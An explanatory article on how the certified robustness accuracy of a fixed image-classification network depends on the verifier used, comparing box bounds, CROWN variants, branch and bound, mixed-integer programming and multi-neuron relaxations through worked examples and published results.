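# How certified robustness depends on the verifier when the trained network is fixed

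## What certified accuracy measures and where the verifier enters

Neural networks that classify images can make mistakes when an image is changed too little for a person to notice. Shifting every pixel by one or two brightness steps is sometimes enough, and an image altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. Certified accuracy measures how well a network resists these changes. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program, the verifier, proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the classification.

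Certified accuracy depends on the network's weights, the test data, the perturbation radius ε (the largest change allowed to each pixel), the verifier, and the time the verifier gets for each image. True robust accuracy, the share of test images that really are robust, depends only on the first three, so for a given test set and ε it is fixed once training ends, though its value may be unknown. A frozen network, one whose weights stay the same between verifications, can therefore have several valid certified accuracies. For a single network on the CIFAR-10 image set, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 12.12% with the verifier that needs the least computation and 63.61% with one that needs much more.

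### What a verifier has to prove

A classifier f gives an image x one score f(x)ᵢ for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. The allowed changes define a set of images around x,

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } j\},$$

which papers call an ℓ∞ ball. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may move up or down by two of the 255 steps in its range, and all of them may move at once. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Even if only whole steps count, that makes up to 5 to the power 3,072 images, so checking them one at a time is hopeless.

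For each of these images, what matters is the margin, the score of the correct class y minus the highest other score:

$$m(x') = f(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} f(x')_i .$$

The image x is robust exactly when m*(x), the smallest margin anywhere in the set, is positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that only the sign of this minimum matters. Determining even the sign is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

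Verifiers therefore start with a lower bound on m*(x), which takes less computation than m*(x) itself. If the bound is positive, m*(x) is positive too and the proof is complete. If the bound is negative, m*(x) may still be positive, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call the problem "undecided". For example, a toy network with two inputs in Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), *Certified Training*, has a smallest margin of 0.3 over the whole input set, so it is robust there. But the kind of bound that takes the least computation is −0.6, so the proof fails.

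### Sound and complete

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), though mostly about another problem, defines two guarantees one might want from a verifier. A verifier is sound if every proof and counterexample it produces is valid, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time.

A certified accuracy guarantees nothing unless the verifier is sound, and everything derived below assumes soundness. A complete verifier will decide every query in finite time, but that time can be longer than anyone will wait. Every real run has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown", much as an incomplete one would. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the complete verifier αβ-CROWN had 45 seconds of search per query, and about 1% of the queries on two common image sets ended as unknown,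 as did 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. Kaulen and colleagues gave the same verifier 1,000 seconds of wall-clock time per image, so the result also depends on the speed of the hardware.

Incomplete verifiers are designed to stop early. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared a range of methods and found that the complete ones took longer, while many of the incomplete ones finished quickly but returned "violated" for properties that hold. A result of "violated" or "not robust" from an incomplete verifier therefore means only that it failed to prove the property.

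Papers differ in what they call a robust image that has no proof of robustness. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call it a false negative. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls it a false positive, because it treats a violation as the thing to detect.

This applies only to deterministic verifiers, which never certify a fragile image. It does not cover randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability.

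### The definition, and a chain of inequalities

Take a test set of N labelled images x₁, …, x_N. For a network f, a verifier V and a time limit T per image, certified accuracy at radius ε is

$$\mathrm{Cert}_{V,T}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : V \text{ proves } m^*(x_i) > 0 \text{ within time } T\,\}.$$

The unaltered image belongs to its own set of allowed changes, so a proof of robustness already includes correct classification. True robust accuracy is the same fraction without the verifier and the clock:

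$$\mathrm{True}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : m^*(x_i) > 0\,\}.$$

Published definitions often omit V and T. Mao and colleagues, for example, call a classifier certifiably robust if it is robust and "there exists a sound verifier" that certifies it. Read literally, this would make certified accuracy equal to true robust accuracy, because a complete verifier with enough time certifies every robust image. In their experiments, Mao and colleagues measured the output of particular verifiers, chiefly MN-BaB, with 1,000 seconds per image. They give those details in the description of the experiments, not in the definition. Maleki and Adibi write that the measured figure reflects both the model's true robustness and the verifier's tightness.

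Two further quantities are easier to compute. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly (papers also call it natural or standard accuracy). Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a given attack A, a program that searches the allowed set for a misclassified image, fails to break. The four line up:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_{V,T}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{True}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{Adv}_A(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{Clean}(f).$$

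The first inequality holds because a sound verifier proves robustness only for robust images. The second holds because a robust image survives every attack, including A. The third holds because adversarial accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly before any attack. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attack and verification as approaching the same value from two sides, with attack over-estimating it and verification under-estimating it.

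Adversarial accuracy, the upper estimate of true robust accuracy, depends on the attacks used, and certified accuracy, the lower estimate, depends on the verifier. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that adversarial accuracy refers to a fixed set of attacks, so an image that withstands them may still fall to a better attack later. A proof of robustness also covers future attacks. Better attacks can reduce the upper estimate, while better verifiers or more verification time can raise the lower one. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier brings the lower estimate to the true value.

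Two sound verifiers can therefore report different certified accuracies for the same network, because each number is only a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, which is unknown. Lower bounds of 12.12% and 63.61%, for example, can both be correct. Two results contradict each other only if one verifier proves an image robust and another program finds an allowed change to the same image that makes the network misclassify it. In that case there is a soundness error, usually in the software.

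The CIFAR-10 network from the start of this section still classified 65.56% of the images correctly under attack. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 63.61%, the strong verifier's result, and 65.56%. The low-compute verifier's 12.12% was correct as a lower limit but nearly useless as an estimate. The verifier gap is the difference between the two verifiers' results on the same frozen network, here 51.49 percentage points.

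Proofs from different sound verifiers can also be pooled, since one valid proof per image is enough. Maleki and Adibi build their method on this. In their introductory example, a tight but computationally demanding verifier alone certified 22% of a set of handwritten digits, and running a looser, less demanding one first raised the total to 36%. In theory, the tight verifier should have certified all of these images by itself, but its solver failed to converge on some of them. Ranking verifiers by tightness therefore does not determine which images each will certify.

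### The networks and the test sets

How easily a verifier finds proofs depends heavily on how the network was trained. Ideally, robust training would minimise the worst loss, or training penalty, over the allowed set. Computing that worst case exactly is as hard as verification, so common methods each use a substitute.

Adversarial training usually relies on an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image to raise the loss and moves it back into the allowed set after each step. Training then uses the loss at the resulting image, which is an underestimate because it cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training uses an overestimate, computed by propagating one interval per neuron through the network and calculating the loss from the resulting box bounds. CROWN-IBP keeps the box bounds for the inner layers but bounds the final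 output with tighter linear functions.

Other methods combine attacks with bounds. COLT runs the attack inside the network, on an over-approximation of the values that a hidden layer can take. IBP-R attacks over a larger region than the one for later verification, and adds a penalty, computed from box bounds, that discourages unstable neurons, the ReLU units whose input can be negative or positive within the allowed changes. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, finds a damaging image with PGD and then propagates box bounds only for a small box around it. If λ is the size of that box relative to the full set, λ = 1 gives back IBP training, and λ near 0 approaches adversarial training. MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, is simpler still. Its loss is a weighted sum,

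$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{adversarial loss} + \alpha \cdot \text{IBP loss}.$$

De Palma and colleagues observe that the best α depends on the verifier used after training and is larger for less precise verifiers. The choice of verifier can therefore influence the trained weights. Comparing verifiers on a frozen network removes that influence and isolates their effect on the proofs.

Most experiments use the same three image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet contains images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, with a radius of 1/255. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets hold 10,000 images each, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of certified accuracy. Researchers use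 the validation set for TinyImageNet because the test labels are not public.

The usual network is CNN7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Müller and colleagues' version has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units and a final classification layer. Mao and colleagues put its size at over 10 million parameters. In their experiments, it reaches a clean accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet without robust training. The details vary between papers. For TinyImageNet, Müller and colleagues crop the images to 56 by 56 pixels, while Mao and colleagues keep them at 64 by 64 and change the last convolution to save computation.

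### Two reasons for a low number

Certified accuracy can be low because the network is fragile, or because the verifier fails to prove many images that are in fact robust. The chain of inequalities gives a first way to tell these cases apart. Adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy is the undecided share, the images that the attack didn't break and the verifier didn't prove robust. The figures below come from the CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues, in percent.

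| Training | ε | Clean | Certified | Adversarial | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 | 0.20 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 | about 36 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 |
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | about 72 |

At 8/255, the IBP-trained network has a certified accuracy of 35.28%, and a better verifier could add at most 0.20 points, so the low figure is due to the network. At the same radius, the PGD-trained network withstands attacks on almost the same share of images, 35.93%, but its certified accuracy is about zero. Its true robust accuracy might match that of the IBP-trained network or be far lower, and we cannot tell which from these two measurements.

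The "about 0" entries also rest on only ten images. Mao and colleagues tried the first ten in the test set, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. They probably stopped there because 10,000 such failures would take about 116 days. If the ten images were a random sample, ten failures would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a certified accuracy as high as 26%.

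The undecided share is only an upper limit on the share of robust images the verifier failed to certify, because a weak attack can also leave fragile images undecided. A large undecided share does not by itself show that a network is fragile. Li and colleagues note that on small models, where complete verification is computationally feasible, it can certify high robustness for networks trained with strong attacks, while most incomplete verifiers cannot.

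## How three kinds of verifier treat the same network

A network with two neurons is small enough to work out by hand the bound that each kind of verifier puts on its smallest margin. Two of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, can take any value between −1 and 1, and the perturbation leaves a third input, c, alone. The margin is

$$m = c - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This could be a classifier with two classes, in which the correct class scores c and the wrong class scores the sum of the two ReLU terms. Write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ for the input of neuron 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the input of neuron 2.

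The example test set has four inputs, all with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and with c equal to 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The perturbation radius is 1. Without a perturbation, both ReLU terms are 0 and the margin is c, so clean accuracy is 4/4.

A perturbation can lower the margin only by raising the ReLU terms. If both neurons are on (their inputs are positive), the terms sum to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, its term is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore c − 2, which makes the first three test inputs robust. For c = 1.5, moving x₁ to 1 and leaving x₂ at 0 gives a margin of −0.5, so an attack succeeds and true robust accuracy is 3/4.

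This argument relied on listing the combinations of on and off states for two neurons. Each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a verifier for a real network needs a way to avoid listing them all.

### Box bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the interval that box bounds assign to each neuron by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

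$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The worst case for a weighted sum moves each input in whichever direction raises the sum, so a negative weight widens the interval as much as a positive one. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the new interval.

In the example, x₁ and x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 1. Every entry of |W| is 1, so z₁ and z₂ both get radius 2 and the interval [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each of these into [0, 2], and the sum of the two terms gets the interval [0, 4]. The bound on the margin is c − 4, which is positive only for c = 4.5, so certified accuracy by box bounds is 1/4.

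The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are each exact, but z₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has an area of 8. The box around it has an area of 16, so half of the box consists of pairs that no input produces. The ReLU step doesn't loosen the intervals. The error in the margin arises when the last layer adds two values that never occur together.

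In a deep network this happens at every linear layer after the first. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the radius by between 10 and 100. ReLU layers shrink it, by about half when nearly all neurons are unstable. In the example, the radius goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and then to 2 again, but the true range of the margin, from c − 2 to c, has a radius of 1.

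Müller and colleagues also proved that if the interval centres are more often negative than positive, the average radius after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the radius before it, so doubling the input radius more than doubles the average output radius. They observed this kind of imbalance in trained networks, so the result is one reason to expect box bounds to get worse quickly at larger ε.

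Some of the loss is avoidable. Suppose the correct class scores h + 1 and the wrong class scores h, where h is a neuron with the interval [0, 2]. The margin is always 1. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 3] and [0, 2], so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last linear layer before bounding it, so h cancels and the bound is 1. This works only for the last layer because a ReLU follows every earlier linear layer.

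Box bounds are attractive because they need little computation. Each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the radius, so bounding an image takes about as much computation as classifying it twice.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds reduce the error by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). DeepPoly, from another research group, propagates linear bounds backwards in the same way.

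The method first needs an interval [l, u] for the input of every neuron. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. Neither case requires an approximation. For an unstable neuron, where l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

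The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

The next step is backward substitution, which starts with the margin written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound on the margin, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear expression in the inputs of those neurons, which are themselves weighted sums of neurons one layer further back. Repeating the replacement layer by layer gives a linear function of the image, a·x + b, that never exceeds the margin. Its smallest value over the allowed changes around x₀ is a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

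In the example, both neurons have the interval [−2, 2], so both upper lines are z/2 + 1. Both enter the margin with a minus sign, so the upper lines are the ones to use:

$$m \;\ge\; c - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2}+1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2}+1\right) = c - 2 - \tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2} - \tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2} = c - 2 - x_1 .$$

The two x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least c − 3. The linear bound therefore proves robustness for c = 4.5 and c = 3.5, so the certified accuracy is 2/4.

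The remaining error arises at the neurons. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and so are their ReLU outputs, but the upper lines give 1.5 for each. These two errors of 0.5 account for the difference between the bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2. Linear bounds therefore lose precision only at unstable neurons, while box bounds lose it where linear layers recombine values. A network with few unstable neurons is nearly linear over the allowed set, so linear bounds are nearly exact.

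The precision requires a lot of computation, mostly for the intervals [l, u]. CROWN computes them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and running a backward substitution from it. For L layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of L²n³ operations, compared with Ln² for classifying one image. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) put the slowdown at a factor of Ln, which would be around 7,000 for seven layers of 1,024 neurons. Their own method, CROWN-IBP, reduces the factor to about the number of classes by using box bounds for the hidden intervals. These intervals are wider, so the upper line at each unstable neuron is looser.

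### Choosing the slope

The slope α of the lower line did not affect the calculation above because both neurons had negative weights. It matters when a network adds the two ReLU terms to its margin, because certification then requires a lower bound on their sum. The true minimum is 0, which box bounds give exactly. Linear bounds replace the sum with α₁z₁ + α₂z₂, whose minimum is −2 times the larger slope, so the bound is 0 when both lower lines are flat and −2 when both have slope 1.

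CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU curve. In the example, u = |l| = 2, so the original rule gives slope 1 and a bound of −2. In the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues state the rule with u strictly greater than |l|, which gives slope 0 and a bound of 0. Exact ties hardly ever occur in a real network, but the example shows the weakness of the rule. The rule sets each neuron's slope separately, and minimising the area at each neuron need not produce the best bound on the margin.

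Linear bounds can also be looser than box bounds in practice. In the CROWN-IBP paper, a small MNIST network trained with IBP had a verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) of 10.68% at ε = 0.3 using box bounds, but 65.26% using CROWN. Linear bounds are tighter for many networks, but this is not guaranteed for CROWN with its standard slopes.

Changing only the lower line can noticeably affect the certified radius. The earlier method Fast-Lin always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest perturbation radius that Fast-Lin and CROWN could each certify on existing CIFAR-10 networks. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, a gain of 26%. The average time per image on a single processor thread rose from 9.0 seconds with Fast-Lin to 16.7 with CROWN.

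Instead of using the fixed rule, the method now known as α-CROWN (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Fast and Complete*) treats every α as a free parameter and adjusts all of them by gradient steps to raise the bound. If a step takes a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, the method moves it back into the range. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound less precise but still sound. In the question about the smallest sum, the gradient steps would push both slopes towards 0 and find the exact answer.

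Linear programming (LP), the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, provides a benchmark for the slopes. An LP verifier allows each unstable neuron any point in the triangle bounded by the upper line, the line ReLU(z) = 0 and the line ReLU(z) = z. Xu and colleagues note that linear bounds with the best slopes equal the LP result when both use the same hidden intervals. The LP result is never worse than the box bound from those intervals, because each triangle lies inside the neuron's box. α-CROWN can do better than the LP because changing the slopes also tightens the hidden intervals, which an LP solver has to hold constant. Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN can also be ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP.

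For the original margin, α-CROWN still gives c − 3, because no free slope appears in the calculation and the intervals for z₁ and z₂ are already exact. The LP also gives c − 3. The triangle is the smallest convex region around a single ReLU curve, so no convex relaxation that treats these neurons one at a time can give a tighter bound. This is an example of the convex relaxation barrier.

### Branch and bound

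Branch and bound gets past this limit by picking an unstable neuron and splitting the problem into two subcases, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. The neuron is exactly linear in each subcase, so its error disappears. The method then bounds each subcase, discards those with a positive bound, and splits the others again. The proof is complete when no subcases remain.

For c = 2.5, the linear bound on the whole problem is −0.5, so the search has to split. Suppose it splits neuron 1 first.

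| Subcase | Expression that limits the ReLU terms | Its largest value | Bound on the margin for c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | z₂/2 + 1 | 2 | 0.5, closed |
| Neuron 1 on | z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 | 3 | −0.5, split again |
| Both neurons on | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | 0.5, closed |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.5, closed |

The search ends with three closed subcases, the leaves of a tree: neuron 1 off, both neurons on, and neuron 1 on with neuron 2 off. With neuron 1 off, linear bounds are enough to close the subcase even though neuron 2 is still unstable, so splitting on neuron 2 to create a fourth leaf is unnecessary. The largest value over the three leaves is 2, the true maximum.

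The first split improved the bound to 2 in one subcase but left it at 3 in the other. The overall bound is that of the worst open subcase, so it stayed at 3. If the time limit had expired then, the verifier would have left the input undecided, the same result as plain linear bounds.

For c = 1.5, the bound in every leaf is −0.5. In the leaf with both neurons on, the network is exactly linear, and the margin is smallest at x₁ = 1. Every point with x₁ = 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1 is a real counterexample, so branch and bound decides all four inputs.

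| c | Box bound | Linear bound | Branch and bound | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | robust |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | robust |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | robust |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | not robust |
| Certified accuracy | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The last column of bounds lists the smallest margin that a full search would find. In practice, the verifier would stop before any split for the first two inputs because their linear bounds are already positive. The verifier gap between box bounds and branch and bound is 50 percentage points for the same weights and test inputs.

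A verifier could also split the input ranges. In the example, splitting the range of x₂ into halves lowers the linear limit from 3 to about 2.67, and splitting it into quarters lowers the limit to 2.4, enough to prove c = 2.5 robust with four pieces. But an image has thousands of inputs, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs that need splitting. According to Xu and colleagues, this is why many of the leading verifiers split neurons instead.

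### Making the splits count

A split also restricts which inputs belong to the subcase, but plain CROWN ignores this restriction. In the leaf where both neurons are on, the ReLU terms add up to 2x₁. This sum is at least 0 because z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0 there, but CROWN lets x₁ go down to −1 and gives a lower bound of −2.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, developed, brings the constraints back in with multipliers. For a neuron that the split has turned on, it subtracts βz from the expression to be minimised, with β ≥ 0. Since z is at least 0 in this subcase, the subtraction can only lower the expression, and a lower bound on the new expression is still a lower bound on the old one. For a neuron that is off, β-CROWN adds βz. In the leaf above, setting both multipliers to 1 gives

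$$2x_1 - (x_1+x_2) - (x_1-x_2) = 0,$$

and the bound rises from −2 to the exact value, 0. The verifier finds good multipliers by gradient steps, just as α-CROWN finds slopes. For a given set of multipliers the cost grows with network size in the same way as CROWN's. The worked margin didn't need any of this, because its worst points happened to satisfy the split constraints anyway.

The multipliers also matter for completeness. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain linear bounds is incomplete by constructing a problem that stays undecided even after every neuron has been split. Part of the difficulty is that some subcases contain no inputs. If one neuron has the input x₁ + x₂ and another has x₁ + x₂ − 1, the second cannot be on while the first is off. A search may still create that subcase, and CROWN may be unable to close it because it ignores the constraints. Xu and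 colleagues used an LP solver for such cases once the number of open subcases reached 12,000. With β-CROWN, raising the multipliers in an empty subcase raises the bound without limit, which shows that the subcase is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete.

A complete search can still be very long, because k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k leaves, which is more than a million for k = 20. The number of leaves the search visits depends on how early the bounds close branches and which neuron it splits first. The 2026 paper *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* treats the choice of splits as what decides whether the method scales.

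Wang and colleagues measured both effects on a benchmark of CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit per query. An older verifier, BaBSR, solves an LP for each subcase and splits the neuron with the highest estimated benefit. On the network called Base, it averaged about 1,000 subcases and 2,368 seconds per query, and timed out on 36% of queries. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule averaged about 510,000 subcases and 226 seconds, and timed out on 6%. A splitting rule that tries out a few candidates before choosing reduced these figures to 208,000 subcases, 118 seconds and 3%.

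β-CROWN computes bounds fast enough to process more than 2,000 subcases per second, whereas the LP-based verifier processed fewer than one every two seconds. Some of that speedup comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and bounds many subcases at once. Solving time also varies widely between queries. β-CROWN solved over 90% of them within ten seconds, but the 3% that timed out account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average if each is counted as a full hour.

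### The same search as a mixed-integer program

Mixed-integer programming expresses all the cases in one optimisation problem and leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable neuron gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1. If g is the neuron's output, the constraints are

$$g \ge 0, \qquad g \ge z, \qquad g \le u\,s, \qquad g \le z - l\,(1-s).$$

The constraints force g = z when s = 1 and g = 0 when s = 0, so the encoding is exact. Stable neurons do not need a switch.

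Solvers usually start by letting the switches take fractional values. Eliminating s from the last two constraints then gives the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) again, so this relaxed problem is the LP with triangles. In the example, it has a solution at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with both switches at 3/4, where each neuron outputs 1.5 and the total is 3. Requiring the switches to be 0 or 1 leads to the same cases as before and a total of 2.

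Gowal and colleagues evaluated their networks with an exact solver because they had found that the verified error of a network "varies greatly with the verification method". They gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried the linear programming (LP) relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as attackable. A certified accuracy attributed to an exact solver can therefore include images that only a relaxation proved robust, which is harmless, and can omit robust images on which both methods failed.

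The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of switches. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a mixed-integer solver adapted to neural networks timed out on 68% of the queries for the Base network. Mixed-integer programming is still useful as one step in verifying small networks. For some fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the available time on mixed-integer programs that tightened the hidden intervals, then ran branch and bound with β-CROWN.

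### Bounding neurons jointly

Splitting is one way past the limit of 3. The other is to relax several neurons together. In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) lie in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and ReLU(z) is never larger than |z|. It follows that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) \;\le\; |z_1| + |z_2| \;\le\; 2 .$$

Adding this one inequality to the LP lowers the limit from 3 to 2, so the verifier certifies c = 2.5 without splitting. The inequality constrains two neurons jointly, and no combination of single-neuron constraints implies it.

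The improvement depends on information about how z₁ and z₂ vary together. If the verifier had only their separate intervals, every pair in the square would count as possible, including (2, 2), and the inequality would be false. Relaxing neurons jointly over a square gives exactly the two separate triangles. A multi-neuron method therefore has to find groups of neurons whose inputs are related, describe the set of values those inputs can take together, and derive inequalities from it.

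*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) relaxes neurons in groups by approximating convex hulls, the smallest convex regions containing the neurons' joint values. Its verifier proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks. Relaxing neurons in groups still doesn't make a verifier complete, because a convex region around the joint values of a few neurons can contain points that the network never reaches. It is also slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the overhead as significant and proposes calculating joint bounds only for selected neurons, where another verifier would split.

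MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues used for most of their results, combines the two approaches. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) add multi-neuron constraints to the bound in each subcase and split whatever remains undecided. Each bound takes longer, but the search needs far fewer of them. An optimiser for graphics processors limits the extra time per bound. On the example network, branch and bound with linear bounds needs five bounds, one for the whole problem and four for the subcases in the table. MN-BaB would need only one if it found the joint inequality.

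Whether better bounds or more splits are worth the extra time depends on the network. For a small convolutional MNIST network, Wang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 15.8% for CROWN at 3 seconds per image, 59.8% for PRIMA at 42 seconds, and 72.7% for β-CROWN with branch and bound at 7 seconds. Attacks put the upper limit at 73.2%, so with splitting, β-CROWN came within 0.5 points of it in a sixth of PRIMA's time. For a residual CIFAR-10 network, CROWN certified 24.1% at one second per image, and PRIMA and β-CROWN both reached the upper limit of 24.8%, only 0.7 points higher. The times are only a rough guide because CROWN ran on a CPU and β-CROWN on a GPU.

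## What theory says about the limits of cheap verifiers

If one verifier's bound is at least as high as another's for every network and input, it certifies every input the other does, so its certified accuracy can't be lower. This condition holds for some pairs of verifiers. Branch and bound starts from linear bounds and can only improve on them, and an LP with the triangle relaxation is never looser than CROWN when both use the same intervals for the hidden layers.

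Either CROWN or box bounds can be tighter, depending on the network. For a neuron h = ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1.5, the smallest value of the margin h + 0.5 is 0.5, since h is never negative. Box bounds give h the interval [0, 1.5] and prove this minimum exactly. CROWN picks the lower line h ≥ z because u = 1.5 exceeds |l| = 1. This line allows h to fall to −1, so the margin bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. In the four-input example, by contrast, linear bounds proved the input with c = 3.5 and box bounds did not. Sound verifiers are therefore only partially ordered, and which of two has the higher certified accuracy can depend on the network.

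The highest lower bound from several sound verifiers is itself sound, so it is always safe to run them all and keep that bound. A verifier can also combine methods at each hidden neuron, keeping the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that any of them finds. These narrower intervals tighten the bounds in later layers, so the combination can certify inputs that none of the methods certifies alone.

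### Why CROWN can lose to box bounds

In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) traced CROWN's failures to its choice of lines. They proved that box bounds are the special case of CROWN in which both lines at every neuron are flat, at heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). A flat line doesn't depend on the neuron's input, so the backward substitution ends after one layer and leaves the interval formula.

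So CROWN matches or beats box bounds if each of its lines is at least as tight as the flat one. The usual upper line always is, but a lower line with slope 1 is not, because it runs below 0 wherever z is negative. Lyu and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the upper line and making the lower line flat at every unstable neuron. They proved that CROWN is then never looser than box bounds, provided the linear bounds on each hidden neuron stay within the interval [l, u]. The proof needs this condition because a line that is tighter inside the interval can be looser outside it.

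On normally trained networks, however, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's usual rule mostly gave tighter bounds than flat lines.

Their main test used a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at ε = 8.8/255 and verified at 8/255. CROWN needed more than 12 GB of graphics memory, and on a CPU it took about half an hour per image, so they ran three less demanding related methods, CROWN-IBP, linear bound propagation (LBP) and CROWN-LBP. LBP substitutes back through only one layer at a time. CROWN-LBP takes its hidden intervals from LBP and runs a full backward substitution for the output. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

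| Lower line at unstable neurons | Box bounds | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's usual rule | 29.90 | 14.34 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Always flat | 29.90 | 29.99 | 29.95 | 30.02 |

The paper gives its sample as 100 test images, which would make every accuracy a whole percentage. The reported accuracies include fractions of a percent, so they were probably measured on the full test set, with the 100 images used only for the average bounds.

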